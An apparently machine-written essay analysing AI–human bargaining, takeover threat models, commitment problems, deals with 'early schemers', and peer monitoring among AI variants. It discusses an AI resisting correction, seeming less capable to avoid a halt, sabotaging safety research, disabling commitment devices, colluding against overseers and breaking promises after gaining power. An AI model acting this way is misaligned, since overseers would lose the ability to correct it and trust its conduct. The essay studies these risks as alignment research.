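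*Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, is the only organism known to have lost its mitochondria completely. It acquired bacterial genes that let it make iron-sulfur clusters elsewhere in the cell. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in the supergroup Excavata*, it probably acquired these genes before it lost the mitochondrion, since its closest relative has the same genes and still has a reduced mitochondrion.

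Such losses are rare, which could encourage people who hope to remain needed. A weak partner can last a very long time if it does one thing the stronger cannot get elsewhere, especially if it takes few resources to keep. Here x is tiny, so even a small contribution is enough. But the most reduced mitochondria have lost all their own genes. Mohseni observes that very unequal partnerships last either because the stronger side still needs the weaker or because it controls how the weaker reproduces, as people do with livestock. In either case, people would not be in charge of their own future.

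In *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) studied a larger sample, of 3,736 plant species. They estimated that the ancient partnership in which root fungi supply plants with phosphorus and other nutrients had broken down completely about 25 times. The loss was stable only where the plant had another partner in its roots or another way to get nutrients, such as eating insects or living off other plants. The alternative sometimes came before the loss and sometimes after it. This pattern fits the model's main claim that a partner is safe while the other side has no substitute for it, although substitutes evolve slowly in plants, while AI developers are deliberately looking for them.

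A partner can also become less useful once it is needed less. Clover gets nitrogen from bacteria in its roots and feeds them carbon in return. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, took soil from Michigan plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 33 years. Clover's preferred bacteria were about a third as common there as in unfertilised plots, and those that colonised the roots more often carried genes that made them poor partners. Unfertilised seedlings got less benefit from the bacteria when inoculated with this soil than with soil from the unfertilised plots. People who no longer do a job may similarly lose the skill. An estimate made a few years earlier of how much an AI depended on them would then overstate what they could withhold from it.

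### What people could still threaten

People have a second kind of leverage if they can make a breakdown costly for the AI. Let c be the loss they could inflict, as a fraction of what the AI would produce with all the resources at its full rate. An AI with no care for people then accepts a share that leaves them above their baseline only if

x < 1 − θ + c.

Suppose x is 0.1, the AI's independence is 0.95, and people could destroy 20 units of its output. At a capability of 100, c is 0.2 and the right-hand side is 0.25, so a good deal is possible. At a capability of 1,000, the same threat gives a c of only 0.02 and a right-hand side of 0.07, so a good deal is no longer possible. People can still destroy 20 units, but the AI now has so much more output that it would rather lose them than accept the deal.

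A threat to shut down a fixed fraction of the AI's data centres would not shrink in this way, as long as people could still carry it out. But a more capable AI might well guard or scatter its facilities, and carrying out the threat also has to be worthwhile for the people making it. Once the AI is fully independent, c has to be greater than x without the first kind of leverage. The relationship is then no longer a mutualism by Mohseni's definition, because the AI would do better if people did not exist, and it has a continuing reason to remove whatever they are threatening it with.

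Laws can raise c by penalizing breaches. But if people can no longer enforce those laws, they have to rely on another AI to do it or on a constraint inside the AI itself. Relying on another AI means depending on it to care about people, and an internal constraint is a form of alignment.

### An AI that needs nothing might take nothing

An AI that gains nothing from people may also gain little by harming them. Barnett (2024) raised this objection in the discussion below the post *Consider granting AIs freedom*. As people became less important to the economy, harming them would get easier, but they would be less of an obstacle to anything an AI wanted. Barnett compared them to today's hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's plans. Barnett recognised that wild animals are a less comforting comparison, because people destroy their habitats without meaning them any harm.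 Unlike wild animals, however, people can negotiate, plan and organise, and they might use technology to enhance their own abilities.

Mohseni agrees that if the AI can get what it wants without touching what people have, failed bargaining ends the mutualism but leaves nobody worse off than before AI. The disagreement is therefore about whether the AI would want the land, energy and materials that people use. An AI whose goal is always better served by more resources would want them, and it could outbid people for them.

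The ability to negotiate may not protect people much. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had argued in the same discussion that a negotiated settlement could amount to extortion, in which AIs offer to spare people in exchange for their property and later demand more. The terms would get worse as AIs stood to lose less by fighting and people had less to offer, until the offer was a painless death for anyone who did not resist. Even that deal would leave both sides better off than a war.

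Barnett answered that extortion was possible but would not leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed, because AIs would create so much wealth. He admitted that this claim needed a fuller defence. Such a defence would have to overcome the problem that more total wealth does not protect a party whose disagreement point has fallen. In the earlier example, AI made every resource in human hands ten times as productive, but people kept only a twentieth of the resources, so their payoff fell from 0.632 to 0.393.

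### How much the AI would have to care

At full independence, with no threat left, people stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. To leave them the share x, it gives up κx of its own output, which it weights by 1 − α. In return it gets people's baseline payoff b, weighted by α. It is willing only if αb is greater than (1 − α)κx, so the alignment it needs is at least

κx/(κx + b).

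This lower bound holds however the two sides bargain. If the AI has almost all the bargaining power, the requirement is somewhat higher, because the last bit of resources does people less good than the first. The table shows both for x = 0.1 and b = 0.632.

| Capability (κ) | Least alignment under any bargain | Alignment needed if the AI has almost all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
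| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

None of these numbers means much by itself, because α depends on the units. If someone counted the AI's paperclips in thousands, a capability of 1,000 would become 1 and the lower bound would drop from 0.99 to 0.14, even though the AI did nothing differently. But in any fixed units, the requirement approaches 1 as κx/b grows without limit.

The required alignment keeps rising with capability only if the AI's goal is what Mohseni calls insatiable, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it relative to what people would get from the same unit. In Mohseni's parameter sweep, 42 per cent of cases required an alignment between 0.9 and 0.9999 when the value of the goal grew with capability. When it did not, no case required as much as 0.9, though most still required some alignment. The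 median requirement was 0.51 where independence, bargaining power and people's losses from conflict were all high. Making an AI's goals satiable would thus greatly reduce the alignment required, but would not remove the need for it.

Growth could also greatly reduce the share of resources needed to support people. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Barnett described a future in which people receive less than 1 per cent of world income but have a high standard of living. The formula gives this idea some support. If m rises as fast as κ, resources in human hands are 1,000 times as productive at a capability of 1,000. People then need only a thousandth of the resources, so κx stays at 1 and the lower bound stays at 0.61 in these units. But people take up space and use food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. And an AI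 with an α of 0 and nothing to fear from people would not give them even that thousandth.

People may want not only a comfortable life from an AI but also the ability to correct it. An AI that values its goal has a reason to resist correction, even if the goal is bounded. Mohseni finds that when the AI has almost all the bargaining power and its goal is fully met, its alignment must be at least r/(r + w), where r is the chance that people with full control would correct it and w is the weight they put on having control. With w at 0.3, the requirement is 0.4 when r is 0.2 and 0.75 when r is 0.9. Better oversight therefore requires closer alignment from an AI that could refuse it. The requirement does not grow with capability, so perfect alignment is not necessary here, but an AI that merely found people harmless and undemanding of resources would not meet it.

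Caring partly about the wrong thing has the same effect as caring less. If half of what the AI values as "human welfare" is some measurement that does not change with how people fare, an α of 0.9 works like an α of about 0.82. Developers would also have to maintain the necessary level of care in every AI with substantial resources, since variants that care less keep more for themselves and may spread.

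### Leverage belongs to whoever controls the scarce input

Treating humanity as one party ignores which people the AI needs. Suppose the AI cannot work without some input, but any of several identical groups can supply it, as when workers can all do the same job. Each group would have a payoff of 0.3 if it made no deal. If one group asks for 0.5, another can offer the input for 0.45, and the groups keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 0.3. The supplier then gets no more than it would have had without a deal, which is well below its baseline, even though the AI depends completely on the input.

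A group that alone controls something the AI needs, such as advanced chips, is in a much better position. Mohseni computed an example in which 5 per cent of the population controls such an input and the AI's capability is 100. This elite stays above its baseline with no alignment until the AI's independence passes about 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when independence is 0.5, and 0.96 when it is 0.9. The gap comes from two further assumptions, that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and would lose more in a conflict. If the rest had the elite's values for both, they would also need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. The assumptions are reasonable for people the AI can easily replace with one another.

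Government control of chips and data centres would preserve some human leverage over AI, but only for whoever held the controls. Political scientists have found that states that depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, and Mohseni expects the same of institutions that no longer need human work. If a few people hold the leverage, how everyone else lives depends on how much those few care about them. The suppliers in the first example could do better by agreeing not to undercut one another, but the AI would then have a strong incentive to offer one of them a little more than the rest to break the agreement.

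## Promises made before a shift in power

Locking in good terms early would help people only if the AI kept its promise once it was much stronger. The obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a party whose power will grow cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms afterward. The political scientist James Fearon used this problem in 1995 to explain why states sometimes fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Robert Powell developed the idea in a 2006 article, *War as a Commitment Problem*.

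### A war that neither side wants

Suppose two parties can either divide an income of 1 per period peacefully or fight over it. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A fight costs each side 1, and the winner takes the whole stream. Today each side would win with probability 0.5, but one party is declining, and from the next period its chance will be only 0.05.

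If the declining party fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, it gets at most the whole income of 1 in this period. In the next period the rising party could expect 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5 from a fight, so it would accept nothing less, and that leaves at most 1.5 for the other side. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35.

So the declining party fights, even though both sides know all the numbers. Each side gets an expected 4, whereas splitting the income equally forever would have given each 5. The rising party would gladly promise an equal split today, but in the next period it would get 5 by keeping the promise and 8.5 by breaking it.

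Whether the declining party attacks depends on the speed of the shift as well as its size. Suppose its chance of winning fell to 0.05 in equal steps over four periods, and the rising party handed over the whole income in the meantime. Waiting would then be worth about 4.42 to the declining party, so it would have no reason to attack. If the fall took three periods, waiting would be worth at most 3.80, and the declining party would still attack.

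### People as the declining party

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies this theory to AIs with roughly human-level power and sets aside dramatically stronger ones because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict. The stronger AIs still matter to the argument because people may expect today's AI to become that strong.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a large shift in power. AI systems improve predictably as developers use more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs increasingly help to build better AIs. Sudden jumps and self-improvement could make the shift fast, which would leave people little time to find allies or reach a compromise. Fear of a rival's growing power has led states to attack, as when Israel struck an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The rising side may also foresee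 such an attack and strike first.

Some bargains would shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI, while permission to improve itself would strengthen it. Even a compromise that allowed only limited self-improvement would shift some power to the AI. Each side therefore has to worry that a concession today will weaken its position in the next round of bargaining.

Goldstein discusses two other causes of war. One is disagreement about who would win. In the example above, if each side believed it had an 80 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 7 from a fight, and no division of 10 gives both sides 7. Such disagreement is likely because people find it hard to measure what AIs can do, have no earlier wars with AIs to learn from, and may assume that AIs will always be docile. The other is a lack of obvious limits to keep a war from escalating. Human enemies sometimes spare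 each other's cities because each has cities to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians.

Goldstein proposes addressing the commitment problem by limiting the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out AIs that improve AIs. This would remove the shift in power, so no promise would have to survive it. The limit would have to bind developers and governments. People already have laws and treaties for that purpose, but competition would give each developer a reason to evade the limit.

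### Halting before the terms get worse

Overseers may be able to stop developing the AI, a less damaging option than war. Mohseni models this choice over two periods. After the first, the overseers can halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep the existing agreement. Otherwise, the two sides bargain again after the transition. The overseers halt when they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the present one. If they would halt at one level of the AI's later independence and bargaining power, they would also halt at any higher level.

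Even when halting is the right choice for people, it can waste a possible gain. A more capable AI might produce enough to make both sides better off than they are now, and people would let the transition continue if the AI could bind itself to giving them a suitable share. In an example Mohseni computed, where the AI's capability rises from 2 to 100 and it does not care about people at all, people halted in 65 per cent of the situations examined even though both sides could have gained from a binding promise.

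The problem got worse when the AI cared somewhat about people. At an alignment of 0.8, the figure rose to 86 per cent, because the AI gave people such good terms in the first period that they had more to lose by continuing. It fell to 43 per cent at 0.99, and to zero at 0.998 and above, where the AI would have given people enough without a promise. These figures depend on the example's units and settings, but they suggest that modest improvements in alignment may not ease the commitment problem.

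People can halt an AI in time only if they know how capable it has become. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI can gain by seeming less capable, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

### Bonds and escrow

If the AI's word is not enough, it could put up a bond, which is property it forfeits if it breaks the agreement. In the worked case, the rising party gains 3.5 by breaking its promise of an equal split, so a bond that it values at more than 3.5 would make the promise credible. A neutral escrow agent could hold the bond until both sides have met their terms.

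A bond held in escrow works only while the AI cannot take the property back. An AI with overwhelming capability could take it from the escrow agent as easily as it could take the income from people. People might instead design a bond that is destroyed automatically if the AI breaks its promise, but the AI would then have a reason to disable the mechanism. Mohseni argues more generally that any commitment device has to bind a party that may later be smart enough to find a way around it. People would also have to negotiate the device's terms with the AI, and they would get better terms while they still have leverage.

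Payment in advance does not depend on anyone keeping a promise later. If the rising party paid an extra 1.65 today, the declining party would find waiting as attractive as fighting, and the rising party would still end up with 6 instead of 4. But AIs generally have no property to pay with. The payment must also be something the AI cannot take back, as in Thompson's credit deals, which rules out land, money and machines if nobody can resist the AI.

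### A guarantor that nobody can overpower

People usually make a promise binding by having someone stronger enforce it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such enforcement helps AI agents built on language models. Two copies of the same model crossed a 16-square board, paying a chip of the matching colour for each step. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so each often needed the other's help. A player who reached the goal earned 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over. The players could promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, but nothing forced them to keep those promises.

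Six models played on 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could reach the goal alone, on 20 neither could, and on the other 40 only one could. Without contracts, the players failed to make 32 per cent of the promised payments on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for Qwen-3-30B.

In the most successful version, the players negotiated before the game which squares each would pay for, and software made the payments automatically. A player who had promised a chip and no longer had one scored zero. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model decided at each turn whether the agreement covered the move.

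| | No contract | Contract run by software | Contract read by a judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players reach the goal, on boards where neither could alone | 61% | 79% | 46% |

Players with ordinary-language contracts did worse than players with no contract. These contracts covered about as many squares as the software contracts, but players under them proposed and accepted fewer of the further trades they needed. Across all boards, the software contracts raised the players' joint score from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On the unequal boards, the weaker player's average score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

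Every contract had an outside enforcer. The game's code moved the chips, and a separate instance of Qwen-3-235B acted as judge, making rulings that neither player could overturn. Both players were copies of the same model, so the stronger one had only a better position on the board. The experiments therefore show what contracts can do when nobody can overpower the enforcer. People dealing with a much more capable AI would not have such an enforcer. A stronger player that gained nothing from the contract and could switch off the software would have had little reason to let the contract stand.

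Another AI could be strong enough to enforce a promise, but people would again have to rely on that AI caring about them. Two superintelligences might solve this problem by jointly building a third that both could inspect, and handing power to it in small steps. People could not join such an arrangement on the same terms if they couldn't check what the third AI would do.

### Deals with AIs that are still weak

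Some researchers want to make deals with AIs that are not yet strong enough to take over. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025) consider a "schemer", an AI that hides its conflict with its developers and acts strategically to further its own goals. The schemer they consider has at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future and expects a more capable model to replace it soon, perhaps with quite different goals, so it has few good alternatives to a deal.

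The developers would offer to pay the AI to reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, and report security flaws. The payment would go to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow, perhaps for years, until investigators had better tools to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

In this arrangement the AI is the weaker party, and the main doubt is whether people will keep their promise. The AI may no longer be in use when the payment is due, it cannot sue, and its developers may be able to train it to believe that a deal exists when none does. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) suggests a legal scheme that would not require AIs to bring lawsuits themselves, because AIs might doubt that human courts would enforce their claims against people.

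The AI has reason to keep its side of the deal because it will be paid only if people remain in control. That reason weakens as the AI's chance of taking over grows. Redwood Research accepts that a powerful AI with unlimited desire for resources would probably ignore the offer and try to take over.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* compares what people could get from such an AI in a trade. They could check some evidence of misalignment at once, for example if the AI showed them a task it had been deliberately failing, but they might need months or years to judge the quality of its safety research. A promise not to take over would be the hardest to rely on, because nearly every copy of the AI would have to keep it for a long time, and people might learn of a breach too late. The taxonomy rates such a promise at low to medium value, below both evidence and useful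 work, because the risk of a breach is so high. So even a supporter of early deals expects little from a promise that would have to hold after a shift in power.

The taxonomy also suggests a way to rely less on long-term promises. People could pay a schemer for a month of honest work, train another model on the results, and then replace the schemer. But there may not be much time to make such deals. If AI improves very quickly, developers might go almost directly from having an AI they can control without a deal to having one that would demand more than they can offer.

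Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making AIs cheaper to pay off by training them to prefer a modest certain gain to a gamble on a large one. Such an AI would take $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. For illustration, suppose a successful rebellion would give an AI everything and a failed one nothing. The table compares an AI that values resources in proportion to their amount with one that values them by their square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good.

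| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Share needed to prevent it, proportional AI | Share needed, square-root AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% |

Risk aversion matters a lot while rebellion is a gamble, but much less once the AI is nearly sure to win. It also does not bind the AI to the terms it first accepted. An AI that accepted 0.25 per cent when its chance of success was 5 per cent would have reason to renegotiate when that chance reached 50 per cent.

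*Agenda*, a plan for making it possible to trade with partly misaligned AIs, considers an even more unequal bargain. An AI that would almost certainly win a fight offers to leave people 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe. People would do better to accept than to fight, but they would need a reason to think the AI would not take their share later. The plan lists this problem of trust as unsolved.

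### Would an AI keep its word?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people should not expect cooperation to enforce itself when AIs are far more capable than their overseers. It describes an AI that is indifferent to people but still weak enough for them to shut down. They let it grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to spend a significant fraction of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful.

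According to the supplement, such an AI probably would not value promise-keeping for its own sake. People sometimes keep promises even when cheating would pay, perhaps because evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than an ability to calculate when reputation matters. Machine learning is unlikely to produce the same dislike. Even people have often broken their promises after becoming much stronger than the other side, as when Europeans broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist them.

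The AI would also have no practical reason to keep the promise, since nobody could punish the AI for breaking it. This is the most extreme form of the commitment problem. In the worked case, the declining party could still expect up to 1.5 in the second period, because it had a small chance of winning and a fight would cost the other side something. If its chance of winning and the cost to the other side were both zero, it could expect nothing.

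Some AIs might be able to bind themselves to a promise, but the supplement argues that people could not tell which ones. It compares people in this position to buyers of used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should accept only if the chance that the car works is above 80 per cent. But if sellers can tell which buyers know nothing about cars, they will offer those buyers the broken ones, so those buyers can't rely on the average quality of cars on the market. An AI may also be wrong about whether it can bind itself. Adults do not usually feel bound by promises they made at age four, and a superintelligence might regard its earlier promises the same way.

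The claim about honour is the easiest to dispute, because it is a prediction about what training will produce. The supplement acknowledges that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. It predicts that a superintelligence would not, but this does not follow from the commitment problem. If training did produce a lasting concern for keeping promises to people, a superintelligence could keep its promises without an enforcer, though that concern would itself be a form of alignment.

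Early deals are a different reply, because they mostly avoid the promise that, according to the supplement, an AI would break. In these deals, people pay weak AIs for things that humans can check, ideally before those AIs or their successors become dangerous. The supplement's practical argument does not apply to a schemer that will never be strong enough to ignore its overseers, but it does apply if a weak AI later becomes a superintelligence, or if people rely on its promise after a stronger successor has taken over.

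The supplement also accepts that a promise could affect what a superintelligence does if people could tell in advance which AIs would keep their word. People would then release only those AIs, so an AI that wanted its freedom would have a reason to be one of them.

### Dispositions that others can read

The philosopher David Gauthier made a similar argument about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A "straightforward maximiser" does whatever is best for itself at each moment. A "constrained maximiser" keeps agreements that benefit it if it expects the other party to keep them too, even when it would gain more by cheating. If others can see which kind of agent they are dealing with, the constrained maximiser does better, because they will cooperate with it. Gauthier thought that people's dispositions are partly visible, and that this could be enough to give constrained maximisers the advantage.

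The payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma show how much visibility an AI's overseers would need. Suppose people keep the terms only with an AI they take to be a constrained maximiser. They recognise a real one with probability p, and mistake a pretender for one with probability q. Whenever they are not convinced, both sides break the terms and get 1. The real constrained maximiser then expects

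3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p,

and the pretender, which gets 5 whenever it fools them, expects

5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q.

Being a constrained maximiser is better than pretending to be one only if p, the chance that people recognise a real one, is more than twice q, the chance that a pretender fools them. If p is 90 per cent and q is 20 per cent, the constrained maximiser gets a payoff of 2.8 and the pretender gets 1.8. If q is 60 per cent instead, the pretender gets 3.4 and does better. If people cannot tell the two apart at all, p equals q, and the pretender does better whenever people are willing to trust anyone.

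A capability gap would probably raise q, because a more capable AI would be better at pretending. A common objection to Gauthier is that even if an agent gains by having a disposition to keep agreements, it may gain more by dropping that disposition once the other side has done its part. An AI able to modify itself might do that, so people would need to predict its future disposition as well as assess its current one.

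Computer programs can make their dispositions fully visible by showing each other their source code. Earlier researchers had described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it defects even against an equivalent program written slightly differently. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot. It reads the other program's code, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system is sound, no program can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates.

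Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic that applies to formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The system can follow this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and each FairBot finds the proof it needs to cooperate.

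An AI's ability to predict a person's choice is not enough to enforce cooperation if the person cannot analyse the AI's code, because the person cannot make cooperation depend on what the AI will do. If the person cooperates anyway, a FairBot will cooperate too, but the person cannot distinguish a FairBot from a program that always defects. Barasz and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone. With the earlier payoffs, defecting gets it 5 instead of 3. It would also defect against a person who cooperates with every AI.

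Agents may be able to cooperate without complete access to each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) studied programs that have only partial information about each other, and found that more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. This could also be a danger for overseers, because AIs that can read one another's code might cooperate against them.

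A weaker party might use its bargaining position to make the stronger one more transparent. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, observe that some agents that read each other's code can reward others for being cooperative and legible without becoming exploitable. People could similarly refuse to give power or resources to any AI whose future behaviour they could not verify. They would have to do so while the AI still needed something from them, and they would need to verify its behaviour without its help. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that if an AI clever enough to fool people offered them tools for checking whether it was lying, they could not tell whether the tools worked.

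## Agents that detect and punish one another's breaches

People who cannot tell whether a highly capable AI is keeping its word might leave the checking to other AIs that can. In peer enforcement, agents about as capable as the offender detect and punish its breaches. This requires peers that can catch a breach and are willing to act on it, but it doesn't require an overseer who can follow what the offender is doing or a guarantor stronger than everyone else.

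### From breach to punishment

Suppose several AIs have agreed to pay for the zinc they use, and one of them takes a shipment without paying. Before the thief loses anything, another AI has to notice that the zinc is missing and work out who took it. The others then have to agree that this was a theft and not, say, the collection of a debt. Finally, some of them have to punish the thief, perhaps by refusing to trade with it, and accept whatever they lose by doing so.

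In a two-party agreement of the kind Telser described, the injured side knows who broke the terms and decides alone how to respond. With many parties, the others must notice the breach, identify who committed it, agree on a response and carry out the punishment. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a thief is punished in only about 41 per cent of cases, so the penalty for a theft worth 10 would have to be more than 24 to deter it.

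Punishment can also fail in a large group because whoever punishes bears the full loss but gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose that stopping the thief would save its peers 100 units in total but use up 5 of the punisher's own. With ten peers, each saves 10, so it is worth punishing the thief even alone, though each would rather another peer did it. With a hundred peers, each saves only 1, so nobody has a reason to act alone, even though the group would come out 95 ahead.

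Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each party can benefit from the others' effort without contributing. Punishment was supposed to solve this same problem. The peers could agree to punish anyone who fails to punish, but that also takes effort, and each would again prefer to leave it to the others. The sums also depend on the theft hurting the peers. If it hurt only humans, the peers might gain nothing by stopping it.

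### What people do when punishing costs them money

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would pay to punish free riders when they had nothing to gain by it. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. Students could keep their units or put them into a shared project, which paid every group member 0.4 units per unit contributed. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 on each unit, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

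If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 units. If one kept everything while the other three contributed everything, the free rider ended with 44 and the others with 24 each.

The students played six rounds like this, and six in which they could also punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Every unit they spent on punishment took 3 units from the target. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. A punisher could therefore never benefit from the target's better behaviour later, so someone who cared only about money would not have punished at all.

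About 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, and about a third did so more than five times in the six rounds. Usually someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. In the last round without punishment, 59 per cent contributed nothing. In the last round with it, 39 per cent contributed everything and 78 per cent contributed at least 15 units.

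Fehr and Gächter thought anger at free riders explained much of the punishment. Evolution gave people that anger, but an AI would have something like it only if training produced it. The experiment also made most steps in detecting and punishing free riders easy. The students saw exactly who had contributed what, nobody could dispute the record, and the targets could not retaliate.

In *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*, Nikos Nikiforakis and Hans-Theo Normann varied how much each unit of punishment reduced the target's earnings. Contributions rose as punishment became more effective. Below a certain level of effectiveness, punishment did not stop cooperation from declining, and groups did worse than if they had been unable to punish.

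In their 2010 paper *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Brian Wallace then gave players unequal power to punish. Some players' punishment did more damage per unit spent than others'. Groups with unequal power cooperated and earned about as much as groups with equal power and the same average effectiveness. The stronger players contributed roughly as much as the weaker ones but punished more and earned more.

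Cooperation survived some inequality, which is mildly encouraging. But the weaker players could still take money from the stronger ones. The stronger players also did more of the punishing, so a group whose strongest member turned against it would lose its most active enforcer.

Retaliation did more damage to cooperation than inequality did. In the experiment reported in *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikiforakis let punished players retaliate, and they did so after about a quarter of all punishments. Although the players were equally strong, cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

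### When the monitors come from the population they monitor

Punishment can also affect which AIs become common. Mohseni considers a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share x and keeps 1 − x. A misaligned variant leaves people nothing, but monitors catch it with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources. On average it keeps 1 − σq, so it spreads at the expense of aligned variants whenever

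σq < x.

The left-hand side is the expected sanction. Suppose x is 0.1, so that an aligned variant keeps 0.9, and σ is 0.5. A misaligned variant keeps 0.95 on average and spreads if monitors catch it one time in ten, but it keeps 0.6 and dies out if they catch it eight times in ten. The two variants do equally well when q, the chance of detection, is 0.2.

Now suppose that the monitors belong to the same population, and that only the aligned ones do the job. If misaligned variants make up a fraction z of the population, the chance of detection falls from its starting value q₀ to q₀(1 − z). Every misaligned variant then makes the others a little safer, and there is a tipping point at

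z = 1 − x/(σq₀).

Misaligned variants die out below this fraction and take over above it. With x at 0.1 and σ at 0.5, the tipping point depends on how good the monitors are initially.

| Detection when all monitors are aligned (q₀) | Misaligned fraction at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.2 or below | No protection |

Good monitors can thus realign a population that is mostly misaligned, but poor ones fail once a fifth of the population is misaligned. If q₀ is below 0.2, even a single misaligned variant can spread. The tipping point is lower when aligned variants are more generous, because a misaligned variant then gains more by keeping what the others give away. At a q₀ of 0.8, the tipping point would drop from 75 to 25 per cent misaligned if aligned variants left people 0.3 instead of 0.1.

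Mohseni expects detection to get harder as AIs become more capable. In one simulation, q₀ falls as capability κ rises, following the formula 0.9/(1 + κ/10). With the same x and σ as in the table, peer monitoring would stop protecting people once κ passed 35. The formula is an assumption, since nobody has measured how detection changes with capability. It would be wrong if monitors' skill at detecting breaches grew as fast as offenders' skill at hiding them.

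The simulation starts with 80 per cent of the population at an alignment of 0.99 or more, and capability then rises from 1 to 1,000. People's average payoff falls below its pre-AI level when capability reaches about 178 if the mix of variants stays fixed, about 110 if selection among variants is slow, and about 7 if selection is fast.

The sanction could be a developer retiring a model or a customer no longer using it. The assumption that variants spread by keeping resources fits best when AIs pay for their own computing power. As long as developers decide how many copies of a model to run, they can take away all of a misaligned variant's resources if they catch it.

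Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch, so that the detection rate does not fall as misaligned variants spread. In the example, outsiders who caught 30 per cent of offenders would be enough however common misalignment became, while insiders who caught 80 per cent at first would fail once three-quarters of the population was misaligned. People are the most obvious outsiders, but they would not be enough if the capability gap pushed their detection rate below 20 per cent. A different developer's AI might do better, provided it had not picked up the same faults in training.

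Caring for people can also create a free-rider problem. When one AI gives resources to people, every other AI that cares about people benefits too and has less reason to give. Mohseni shows that in equilibrium an AI gives something only if every AI that cares more has already given all it has. The AIs that care most therefore grow most slowly. If even one AI with resources cares too little, people's share eventually falls to a level that leaves them no better off than before AI.

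### Giving several agents the power to prevent a harm

Punishment comes after a breach, which is too late if the breach leaves nobody able to respond. Peers might instead have the power to prevent the breach. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) calls an agent responsible for a harm if, at some point in the decision process, it had a strategy that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents did. A process has "k-oversight" if each harmful outcome it can produce has at least k responsible agents.

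In their example, six factories stand around three lakes. Each factory in turn has to dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes it can reach. Four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die only if all four dump there. If one AI decides for all six factories, it can always save the fish by spreading the loads evenly, but nobody can stop it if it chooses not to.

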